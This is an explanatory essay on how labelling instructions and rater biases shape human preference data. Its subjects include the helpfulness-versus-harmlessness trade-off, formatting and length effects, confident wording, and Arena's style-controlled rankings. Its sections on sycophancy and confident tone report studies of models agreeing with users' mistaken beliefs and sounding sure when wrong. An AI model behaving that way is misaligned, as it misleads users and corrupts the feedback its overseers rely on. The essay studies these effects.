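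So the reward model learned one definition of "better", and OpenAI judged the finished model by another. InstructGPT still made things up less often than its predecessor, GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should come only from text the user supplied, such as summaries (21% of the time, against 41%). An invented detail in a summary is unhelpful as well as untrue, so labelers would mark it down under either order of priorities. The order matters when a response can do better on one criterion by doing worse on another.

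Under the evaluation instructions, a more truthful and harmless response should usually win over a more helpful one. The more helpful response should win only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a "high stakes" subject such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

OpenAI also stopped asking contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", because they had to guess how someone might eventually use it. It replaced that question with narrower ones, such as whether the text had violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These are easier to answer from the text alone, but they miss harm that depends on how someone uses the output.

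OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's labellers agreed with researchers 63% of the time. Comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's more detailed instructions, because they measure different kinds of agreement and the two groups judged different material. OpenAI had also selected its main team partly for agreeing with researchers on a test. That selection doesn't seem to explain the 73%, as a second group who had not taken the test agreed 77% of the time.

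### One medical question under four instructions

Suppose a user writes, "I want to come off my antidepressant but can't see my doctor for a month. How do I do it?" The first response gives a week-by-week plan for lowering the dose and lists withdrawal symptoms to watch for. The plan would suit many people but would be too fast for some. The second response explains that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and advises the user to keep taking the drug and phone a pharmacist or the doctor's office. It gives no plan for lowering the dose.

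The table sets out what a labeller would probably do if they followed each instruction as written.

| Instruction | Labeller selects | Response counted as better |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness: choose the more helpful and honest | The plan | The plan |
| Anthropic, red-teaming: choose the more harmful | The plan | The cautious reply |
| OpenAI, training: helpfulness first | The plan | The plan |
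| OpenAI, final evaluation: truthfulness and harmlessness first | The cautious reply | The cautious reply |

In Anthropic's two tasks, the labeller clicks on the same response, but the label has the opposite meaning. Under OpenAI's final rule, the choice depends on the subject. The plan is much more helpful and only slightly less safe, so it meets the first two conditions for an exception, but it fails the third because it is medical advice. If the question were about removing a wine stain from a sofa, a detailed answer with a similarly small risk would rank above a cautious one.

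Labellers rarely apply priorities so strictly. It is more realistic to suppose that they weigh the criteria, and the Bradley–Terry model can accommodate that. Let the plan be 2 points more helpful and 1.5 points less safe, and let w be the weight that the labeller gives to helpfulness:

P(plan chosen) = σ(2w − 1.5(1 − w))

If the instructions lead labellers to give helpfulness a weight of 0.7, they choose the plan 72% of the time. At a weight of 0.3, they choose it 39% of the time. The majority changes sides when the weight falls below about 0.43, although the responses and the labellers' opinion of them have stayed the same. (All these numbers are for illustration.)

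If a developer pools equal numbers of labels from both groups, the plan wins 56% of the time. A reward model trained on the mixture would score the two responses almost equally, although neither group of labellers considers them almost equally good. The pooled labels would also look noisy, and a developer who didn't know about the two sets of instructions might try to reduce the noise by buying more labels.

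Labellers given the same instructions can also split in this way, because "helpful" can be read in more than one sense. Askell and colleagues describe a helpful assistant in one passage as one that attempts the task the user set, and in an appendix as one that tries to do what is in people's best interests. The first reading favours the plan, but a labeller who takes the second may well choose the cautious reply and sincerely call it more helpful.

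### "Clear" makes style part of the task

Instructions about truthfulness and harmlessness direct a labeller to a response's content, but an instruction to prefer clear writing directs them to its presentation. Headings, short paragraphs and numbered steps often do make a text easier to follow, so a labeller who rewards them is doing what the developer asked.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces NVIDIA's guidance for a dataset of roughly 7,000 human-labelled pairs. Labellers had to prioritise four qualities in a fixed order: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. If the user hadn't asked for a format, labellers were to favour the better-formatted response. Clarity meant being easier to understand or generally better written, and unnecessary length counted against a response.

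The order protects accuracy only if the labeller knows which response is accurate. Of the two leap-year answers in the first section, the plain, correct one should beat the bold, wrong one, because correctness comes before formatting. NVIDIA told labellers to search the internet when unsure, which Anthropic had not expected of its labellers. But a labeller who half remembers the rule may feel sure enough not to search and consider the answers equally correct. They would then move on to formatting, the next quality, and vote for the wrong answer while following the guidance exactly.

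Labellers also recorded how much better the winner was. They were supposed to choose "slightly better" only if the responses did not differ in correctness or in following instructions, so the deciding factor had to be formatting, clarity or taste. If everything else was equal, the shorter response was supposed to win. The overall preference was slight in about a third of all pairs, or 43% of the pairs that had a winner. If labellers followed the guidance, surface features or ease of reading decided roughly two fifths of the labels used for training. The true share could be higher or lower, since the overall strength is an average of three people's labels and nobody checked how closely they followed the rule.

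Style could also earn the strongest label. NVIDIA told labellers to choose "much better" if one response was correct and the other was not, and also if there were major differences in readability and formatting. Both kinds of label can then carry the same weight in training. The best reward models that Wang and colleagues trained used a modified version of the usual loss:

loss = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

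Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair labelled "much better" for its layout counts three times as much as a pair labelled "slightly better", and as much as a pair labelled "much better" because one response is wrong. The method improved results on RewardBench, the test set of known better and worse responses, from 91.5% to 92.7%. That gain shows that the strength of a preference is useful information overall, but not whether the strong labels based on layout helped or hurt.

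The worked examples in the guidance could also teach labellers to prefer longer, more structured responses, even though the rules penalise needless length. In one example, a prompt about photosynthesis has two responses. The first is a long explanation with numbered stages and bullet points, and the second covers the subject in three short paragraphs. The sample verdict is that both are correct, but the first is slightly better because of its style and formatting and some additional facts.

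### What labellers' written reasons can show

NVIDIA's labellers also explained each choice in writing, usually in about four sentences. Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 24 factors each explanation discussed. Only 5.9% mentioned a stylistic factor and 1.4% a sycophantic one, such as agreeing with the user's stated beliefs. The researchers took these low figures as a sign that their guidance had focused labellers on substance.

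The 5.9% figure for style depends on what the researchers counted as stylistic. Their stylistic group has ten factors, including being friendly, funny, persuasive or authoritative. They grouped being well structured (mentioned in 13.5% of explanations), concise (19.7%) and well written (38.0%) with substantive qualities such as truthfulness. That grouping is reasonable if the aim is to see whether labellers followed the guidance, which asked for clear and well-formatted responses, but it means the 5.9% leaves out most surface features.

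The labellers also wrote their explanations after reading what NVIDIA wanted them to value. Someone told to put correctness first will tend to write about correctness, whatever drove their choice. If a confident tone makes a response seem more reliable, the labeller sincerely sees it as more accurate and describes it that way. Only 0.3% of explanations mentioned how authoritative or assertive a response was. Assertiveness may have had almost no effect, or labellers may have described its effect as "informative", a factor that 63.7% of explanations mentioned.

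Labellers can have a real bias and rarely mention it, even if they report their reasons perfectly. The mild taste from the first section, b = 0.2, changes only five in a hundred choices between equally good responses. If the labeller mentioned it in exactly those five cases, the mention rate would be 5%, slightly below the figure Wang and colleagues found reassuring, and the reward model would still learn the bias.

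The analysis seems to have favoured clear cases, too. The researchers counted words in one explanation per pair, written by a labeller who had given the same verdict as the group overall. This leaves out pairs on which the group had no overall preference, where style is most likely to decide an individual vote. NVIDIA also didn't run a comparison group without the guidance, so even if the 5.9% figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the instructions lowered it. To find out whether a feature affects choices, researchers have to change the feature while keeping the content the same.

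### When labellers don't know enough to judge

Every instruction about accuracy assumes that the labeller can recognise an accurate response. Developers have differed on what labellers should do when they can't. OpenAI had its contractors skip prompts if the task was very unclear, while NVIDIA let its labellers skip a task they felt unable to rate well.

TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google, by contrast, had stopped letting the contractors who rate responses from Gemini, its chat model, skip prompts that required specialist knowledge. Their new instructions were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise.

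In a medical or legal answer, a layperson best understands the tone, the layout and how thorough it looks. In the first section's example, a much worse response with an attractive feature got 14% of the votes from labellers who could see the gap in quality. If a fifth of the pool can't see the gap and chooses by the feature alone, that share rises to 22%. The worse response still loses, but by less than it should, and the same mix of labellers could reverse the result when the two responses are closer in quality.

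A developer could use the note about missing expertise to limit the damage, by giving those ratings less weight or using them only to assess readability. Public reporting doesn't establish whether Google did either. The policy is partly defensible, since experts are scarce and a layperson can reliably tell whether an explanation is understandable. The risk is in combining that judgment with everyone else's into a single quality score.

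### Scoring one response at a time

Developers can also change the form of the question. In NVIDIA's dataset, the same labellers first rated each response separately for helpfulness, from 0 to 4, and then chose between the two, so their ratings can be compared with their choices.

The two methods mostly led to the same result, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the strength of the preference. But when both responses had the same helpfulness score, labellers still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage of comparisons, which pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale. They are probably right, but the guidance affects what those differences are. If two responses are equally helpful and the labeller can't call a tie, the choice will often depend on formatting, clarity or length, as NVIDIA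 had instructed.

The preferences gave a modest advantage in training. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and further training on the preferences raised its score to 93.7%. Training on pairs made from the ratings instead gave a score of 92.9%. So the comparisons seem to contain a little information that the ratings lack, though the differences are under a point. The design can't show how people would have chosen without rating first, because most people who have just given one response a 3 and the other a 2 will prefer the first, if only to be consistent.

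Developers also decide what to do with close calls. Anthropic discarded every comparison in which the labeller had expressed the weakest available preference. NVIDIA kept slight preferences when labellers agreed on them, and removed pairs that averaged out to no preference or had a wide spread of opinions. This filtering raised its corrected agreement score from 0.49 to 0.88 by removing many of the cases on which labellers disagreed, not by making the instructions clearer. A preference for good formatting would survive the filter if labellers shared it.

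### A detailed rubric against a plain choice

If vague instructions let style influence the choice, one obvious remedy is a rubric, a written list of criteria. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. For each of 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief or revising a contract clause, they varied the prompts given to Claude Opus 4.6 to produce documents at three levels of quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed different ways of creating the levels and judged that varying the prompts gave realistic differences. Lawyers from the same pool then assessed the documents both by rubric and by comparing pairs, giving 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices between two documents. Legal experts had written and reviewed a specific rubric for each task.

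The plain choices recovered the intended order much more accurately than the rubrics did. Their average rank correlation with it was 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With three items, swapping two neighbours reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.908 means the plain choices gave exactly the right order in most tasks. They also took less than half the time. AI judges showed the same pattern.

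The gap between single judgments was far smaller. A lawyer's choice in a plain comparison matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores for a pair matched it 54.2% of the time. The high correlation comes from combining many choices. Each task had about 51, or 17 for each pair of quality levels if they were evenly spread. If each choice is independently right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 is right more than 90% of the time.

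The result is a reason not to assume that more detailed criteria produce better judgments. A rubric directs attention to what its writer thought of in advance, and an experienced reader may notice other things. A rubric also doesn't necessarily exclude style, since those in this study gave points for structure and style as well as substance. Yang and colleagues also cite research on the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores a person gives on each criterion, so someone who likes a document's layout can score it higher on legal analysis.

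But the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of wording, because two things changed at once. The rubric group scored documents one at a time against explicit criteria, while the comparison group compared two documents without those criteria. Psychologists have known since Thurstone's work in the 1920s that people tell two things apart more reliably than they score one alone, and that could explain much of the difference between the groups. The specific rubrics also matter, because they were written to grade legal work in general, not to detect the differences that these prompts created. Separating the effects would require a third group that compares two documents using the rubric.

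The lawyers may have recovered the intended order without judging the law. The prompts defined the quality levels, and a prompt that asks for better work can easily produce longer or more polished work as well. If these prompts did, a lawyer who simply favoured the longer document would score well on this test. Documents of equal length at all three levels would give the lawyers fewer cues besides the legal work.

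## Do labellers prefer confident answers even when they are wrong?

A labeller who can't tell which response is correct may judge each one by how confident it sounds. Assertiveness is the usual term for how confidently a response states its claims, whether or not they are true.

A response can seem confident in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse. The leap-year question from the first section shows the difference:

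| What makes the response seem confident | Example |
|---|---|
| A confident opening | "Yes, absolutely!", followed by an ordinary explanation |
| Confident wording throughout | "Clearly", "definitely" or "without doubt" in one claim after another |
| No hedging | "2100 is a leap year." |
| Agreement with the user | The user writes that 2100 must be a leap year, and the response confirms it |

A response can open with "Absolutely!" and then hedge every claim, or agree with the user tentatively. A labeller may dislike hedging without favouring words like "definitely".

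### Quality scores are a weak guide to accuracy

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments on models of the time. The first used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four models. One group of labellers rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten types of error, if any, each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score.

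Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest.

The analysis used the errors that labellers marked, which may differ from the errors the texts contained. Anyone can see a refusal, but a false claim takes work to find, so labellers agreed more about refusals (0.94) than about factual errors (0.64). If the people rating quality didn't notice the false claims, they couldn't have marked the text down for them. Whether labellers miss false claims or don't care much about them, their quality scores are weak evidence that a response is accurate.

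As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues also paired some responses with the wrong prompt. Labellers correctly rated these below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect something like the halo effect from the previous section, where labellers who form a poor first impression expect to find errors.

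Some labellers may have had a better reason for marking a response as false. Two of the three tasks were summarising an article and describing a product, and a description of a kettle is in a sense false if the product is a lamp. The labellers weren't marking every kind of error, because they marked no more repetition or refusals than usual.

When labellers checked for errors before rating quality, their ratings tracked almost every type of error more closely than the ratings of people who judged only quality.

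### Labellers missed more errors in assertive text

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by adding an instruction that labellers couldn't see. One version told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for very simple or very complex language, and some of the 1,500 outputs had no added instruction. Three separate groups of labellers rated the outputs' quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

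| Hidden instruction | Labellers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Labellers marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious text as in assertive text, although the researchers found errors only half as often in the cautious text. Even if every error the labellers marked was real, they caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious text, 21% in ordinary text and 9% in assertive text. They also missed more misrepresentations of the prompt in assertive text.

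Labellers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they seem to have spent little time on it. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical labeller took less than three minutes to check both responses for seven types of error.

The researchers' own checks are a weak point because they knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The percentages also correspond to small counts, about 14 factual errors in 57 assertive responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The difference between assertive and cautious responses is probably too large to be chance, but the difference between assertive and ordinary responses could easily be chance.

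Besides differing in tone, cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and labellers may have found those claims easier to check. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, so the remaining cautious responses may have been to easier prompts. They report that including refusals didn't change the conclusions much, but that doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of length.

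### Why a correlation of 0.68 doesn't settle the matter

More assertive responses also got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did responses with more complex language (0.53). A preference for assertiveness could explain the first correlation, but so could several other things.

A model with a good answer may state it more firmly, in which case labellers are rewarding the answer. Or labellers may see a good response as more assertive because it is good. The wording of the question makes this more likely, since labellers were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a well-argued response is persuasive almost by definition. Different people rated assertiveness and quality, so the correlation between the two ratings can't come from one person trying to be consistent, but two people can share the same favourable impression.

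The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose which outputs to generate with them. Outputs with the cautious instruction had the lowest quality scores, while the assertive instruction raised scores slightly. So asking a model to sound unsure makes people like its output less. But some of that dislike is reasonable. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model said that it didn't know much about the subject and briefly described how to make ordinary gin. A labeller who wanted a sloe gin recipe would mark that down whatever its tone.

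### What happens when only the wording changes?

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, separated tone from content more cleanly. They showed each of 800 people one example, consisting of an image, a description of a moral situation, and a model's judgment of it with an explanation. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers then set the tone at random to hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that") by swapping individual words.

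Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These averages seem to include sound explanations, where any reported error was a false alarm. But participants reported errors in only 15.5% of sound explanations, so fewer false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the drop. The result supports the earlier finding that people notice fewer errors in confident text, and this comparison does not have the earlier one's differences in length and refusals.

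Tone made no clear difference, however, to how much participants agreed with the judgment or said they would trust the system. Park and colleagues interpret this as a split between scrutiny and trust, but the study could also have missed a small effect on trust. Participants who missed a planted flaw rated their trust about 1.1 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those who caught it. If a confident tone makes one more person in ten miss a flaw, average trust should rise by only about 0.1 points. Participants rated their trust 0.14 points higher for confident explanations than for hedged ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

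The participants also judged one explanation at a time, so the experiment doesn't show which of two they would have chosen. The explanations came from GPT-4V, now an old model, and concerned moral questions on which people have their own views. Tone may matter more when readers have no other basis for judging an answer.

Two experiments give some support to that idea. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions when it didn't hedge them. Acceptance fell to 34% when the researchers added hedges to every wrong contribution and no correct ones. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made no statistically significant difference, and 13 of those 42 hedges were on correct contributions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their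 own decisions when the AI's certainty was high.

Newer experiments partly replicate the effect. Confident wording makes people report fewer errors, and a well-placed hedge makes them less willing to accept a wrong answer. None of these experiments collected preference labels, so they don't show how often labellers would prefer a confident, wrong response to a hedged, correct one.

### Labels penalise hedging but don't reward emphasis

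In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases that express confidence (strengtheners, such as "I'm certain") or doubt (weakeners, such as "I think" or "maybe"). The datasets, which included Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, were used to train an open reward model.

Weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) were more common in rejected responses than in chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47%), but so were strengtheners (expressions of certainty), though only slightly (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, labellers chose plain text 9% more often than text with strengtheners, and chose text with weakeners least often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

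This fits the quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where making a response cautious lowered its score more than making it assertive raised it. It also means a model could win more comparisons by dropping "I think", without adding "definitely".

However, the datasets don't clearly show that labellers are biased against hedging. A model that doesn't know the answer may be more likely both to hedge and to give a poor response. Labellers could then reject the response for its content, and hedges would still appear more often in rejected responses. To separate the effect of hedging from that of content, researchers would need pairs of responses with the same content, one hedged and one not.

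Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model on short answers about capital cities, worded in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with strengtheners 0.82 and statements with weakeners −1.86. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with the average plain score would beat one with the average score for weakeners more than 99% of the time. This preference is far stronger than the one in the labels, perhaps because real pairs also differ in content. These scores come from one reward model and one very simple kind of question, so the gap may not be as large for longer responses.

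### No study seems to isolate the opening sentence

Labellers read most of the words at the start of a response, so a confident opening could influence their choice more than confident wording later on. No published study seems to have tested this by changing only the first sentence of a full response and asking labellers which version they prefer.

The closest test of this question is a quiz that Zhou and colleagues gave to 25 people. Participants saw a hard question about a country's capital and only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…". They then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it about 90% of the time if the beginning expressed certainty, and looked it up about 90% of the time if it expressed doubt. They relied on plain beginnings, such as "The answer is…", almost as often as on those that expressed certainty, which suggests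 that people take the absence of a hedge as confidence.

The quiz shows that a few opening words can change what people do when they have no other information. Labellers can read the whole response, so the opening might matter much less when the explanation is clearly good or bad. Researchers could easily test this on existing material. They could put "Yes, absolutely!", "I think so" or nothing before the same explanation, use both correct and incorrect explanations, and compare how often labellers prefer each version.

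### Agreement with the user is a separate preference

A response can also win by telling users that they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more authoritative, and used those comparisons to predict the labeller's choice. Their formula is the first section's style formula with many terms in place of one:

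P(A chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )

Each φ, like Δs, records which response has more of a feature, and each α, like b, is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response labellers chose, though authoritativeness predicted better in some versions of the analysis. Labellers also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% is a b of about 0.24, close to the mild taste in the first section's example.

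The ranking needs some caution for two reasons. Sharma and colleagues combined agreement with the user's stated views and with their implied views into one effect because they couldn't separate the two reliably, and this may partly explain why the effect ranked so high. GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful, and its mistakes could have caused some of the effect of truthfulness to be attributed to another feature.

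They then ran a test closer to the title question. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Labellers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and a convincing response that agreed with the mistake. To make the wrong responses as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and used a reward model to pick the best. Five people judged each pair, without access to the internet.

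Labellers tended to choose the correct response, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. This suggests that people don't simply prefer a convincing answer to a true one, and that they are easier to mislead where they know less. The labellers weren't the users who held the mistaken belief, so the result doesn't show how much people like being agreed with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, which suggests that people may find agreement more appealing when the opinion is their own.

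*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), an update from Meta, finds a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. The researchers used an AI model to grade how far each response sided with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The researchers used it to grade responses in Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena (the public site now called Arena), and Community Alignment, a dataset with labellers in five countries.

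In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, labellers preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and just over 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, since agreeing with a user who is right is correct. In Anthropic's data, the preference was larger for valid factual claims than for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

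Arena showed the reverse. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters chose the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena's voters are ordinary users who often judge replies to their own claims, which might partly explain the gap, but the three datasets also differ in their topics and models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who judges, what they see and what they are asked to do.

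### When is confidence a fair cue?

Labellers may have good reason to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, because people who know a subject usually have less reason to hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility once listeners learn of their mistakes. Hedged claims lose less credibility when they turn out to be wrong. The risk of losing credibility gives people a reason to claim certainty only when they have it.

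Confidence was also some guide to correctness in older chat models. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to show their reasoning or certainty, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Suppose a labeller who knows nothing about the subject sees one answer of each kind, and the two answers' chances of being right are independent. When only one is right, picking the confident answer will be correct about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for flipping a coin.

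Confident wording is a useful cue to correctness only if a model hedges less often when it is right than when it is wrong, and the size of that difference determines how useful it is. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedged answer had been wrong, an answer without a hedge would have had only about a 36% chance of being right, compared with 33% for all answers.

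Models vary a great deal in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that some used strengtheners and weakeners very accurately, while others sounded surer when they were wrong. A labeller who compares anonymous responses can't know which kind of model wrote them. A confident tone also doesn't indicate accuracy if it comes from an instruction, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, or if training has taught the model to sound sure of everything.

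Feedback can correct misplaced trust, but slowly. In another version of the capital-city quiz, participants learned after each of 50 questions whether the AI had been right. When its wording matched its accuracy throughout, they made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident but wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and made the right decision only 86% of the time in the rounds where the AI's wording was accurate. Labellers who never find out whether the confident response was right don't get this chance to adjust.

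## How much do length, lists, bold type and citations sway the choice?

Tone is hard to measure because someone has to judge how confident a response sounds. A program can count words, lists and bold phrases, so researchers have studied layout using far more votes, many of them from Arena, the public comparison site.

Researchers usually estimate the effects of length and answer quality on the choice in one regression. Stronger models may write longer and better responses, so how often the longer response wins could reflect quality as well as length.

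### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to its votes, with a single strength for each chat model in place of a score for each response. In 2024, its research group added four style terms, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how far the two responses differ on one feature, and its γ is that feature's weight, like b in the first section. The features are length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the numbers of markdown lists, headers and bold passages. The regression looks for the strengths and style coefficients that together best explain the votes.

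Each difference is relative to the total:

z = normalise((count_A − count_B) / (count_A + count_B))

Twenty extra tokens hardly matter in a response of 500 tokens but double the length of a response of 20. The fraction reflects this, at 0.02 for 520 tokens against 500 and 0.33 for 40 against 20. It is odder for lists, because it equals 1 whenever only one response has any, whether that response has one list or ten.

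LMSYS doesn't define "normalise". If it means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, each coefficient gives the effect of a typical difference in a feature, namely one standard deviation. The table then shows how often a response with that much more of the feature beats a response from an equally strong model.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Wins | Coefficient, markdown features only | Wins |
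|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 | 52.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 | 51.1% |
| Bold | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 | 51.4% |

Suppose the standard deviation of the fraction is a third. A response one unit ahead on length is then twice as long as its rival, since (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3, and doubling a response's length would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 56%. A response one unit ahead on all four features wins 58% of the time.

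Length matters far more than the other features. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, presumably because responses with lists tend to be longer. The coefficient for length barely changes (0.267 alone, 0.249 with the markdown features). So these votes provide little evidence that people prefer lists when length is held equal. These coefficients are averages over every kind of prompt, though, so opposite effects could partly cancel if, for example, lists help in recipes and hurt in letters of condolence.

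### Where the estimate comes from

The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length only because each model's responses vary in length. For example, if a model usually writes 300 tokens, the regression tests whether it wins more often when it writes 600.

Longer responses might win more often for a good reason, because models may write more when they have more to say. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps could make a response both longer and better. The regression gives each model a single strength, averaged over all its responses, so it attributes this improvement to length. LMSYS therefore describes the analysis as observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Even a perfect estimate of length's effect would not show whether voters are wrong to like longer responses.

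The regression can also find only the features someone thought to include. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had a language model suggest features instead. GPT-4o compared each text with five others and proposed five yes-or-no descriptions of it. The researchers grouped near-duplicates, dropped descriptions that fitted fewer than 5% of texts, and added the rest one at a time, choosing whichever most helped another model predict the original text. Models that predicted human preferences from these features did as well as or better than models that used features written by experts. However, the selection step favours features that describe the responses well, and a feature can be common and distinctive without affecting anyone's vote.

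### Small effects moved some models a long way

Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time, and A's responses are longer by one unit on average. A 55% win rate is a gap of 0.201 in log-odds. Length accounts for 0.249, more than the whole gap, so adjusting for it lowers A's win rate to 49% and puts B ahead.

Something similar happened on the real leaderboard in August 2024. The table shows how six models' overall ranks changed under each kind of control.

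| Model | No control | Length | Markdown | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell well behind much larger models that they had been level with. Rankings changed similarly on hard prompts, where GPT-4o-mini dropped from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. LMSYS's summary says that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

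Claude 3 Opus gained much more from controlling for markdown than from controlling for length, although length has the larger coefficient. A model's gain or loss depends on both the coefficient and how much its style differs from that of other models, so Opus probably used less markdown than its rivals. The markdown-only control also captures some of the effect of length, as the coefficients for lists showed.

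### A different group of users

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard run by Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the app occasionally prompts them to compare that model's next response with another model's. They can choose either response or say that both are good or both are bad.

A response 2,000 tokens longer than the one it was compared with won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are probably the same comparisons counted from each side, with ties making up the other 13%. Excluding ties, the longer response won 77% of the time.

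The 77% win rate is for a gap of 2,000 tokens, or around 1,500 words, which is very large for two chat responses. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 56% from Arena. If the log-odds of winning grow in proportion to the gap, the longer response would win 53% of the time at a gap of 200 tokens. The 77% is also a raw win rate, so it includes any tendency for better models to write more.

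Scale AI then ran its own regression, with terms for length, markdown and loading time. Users favoured longer responses and more formatting, as Arena's voters had. The Gemini models wrote the longest responses in the comparison. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Scale AI reports the direction of these effects and the changes in rank, but no coefficients.

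OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through the interface Scale AI used. It rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for markdown alone, but was ninth again with all three controls.

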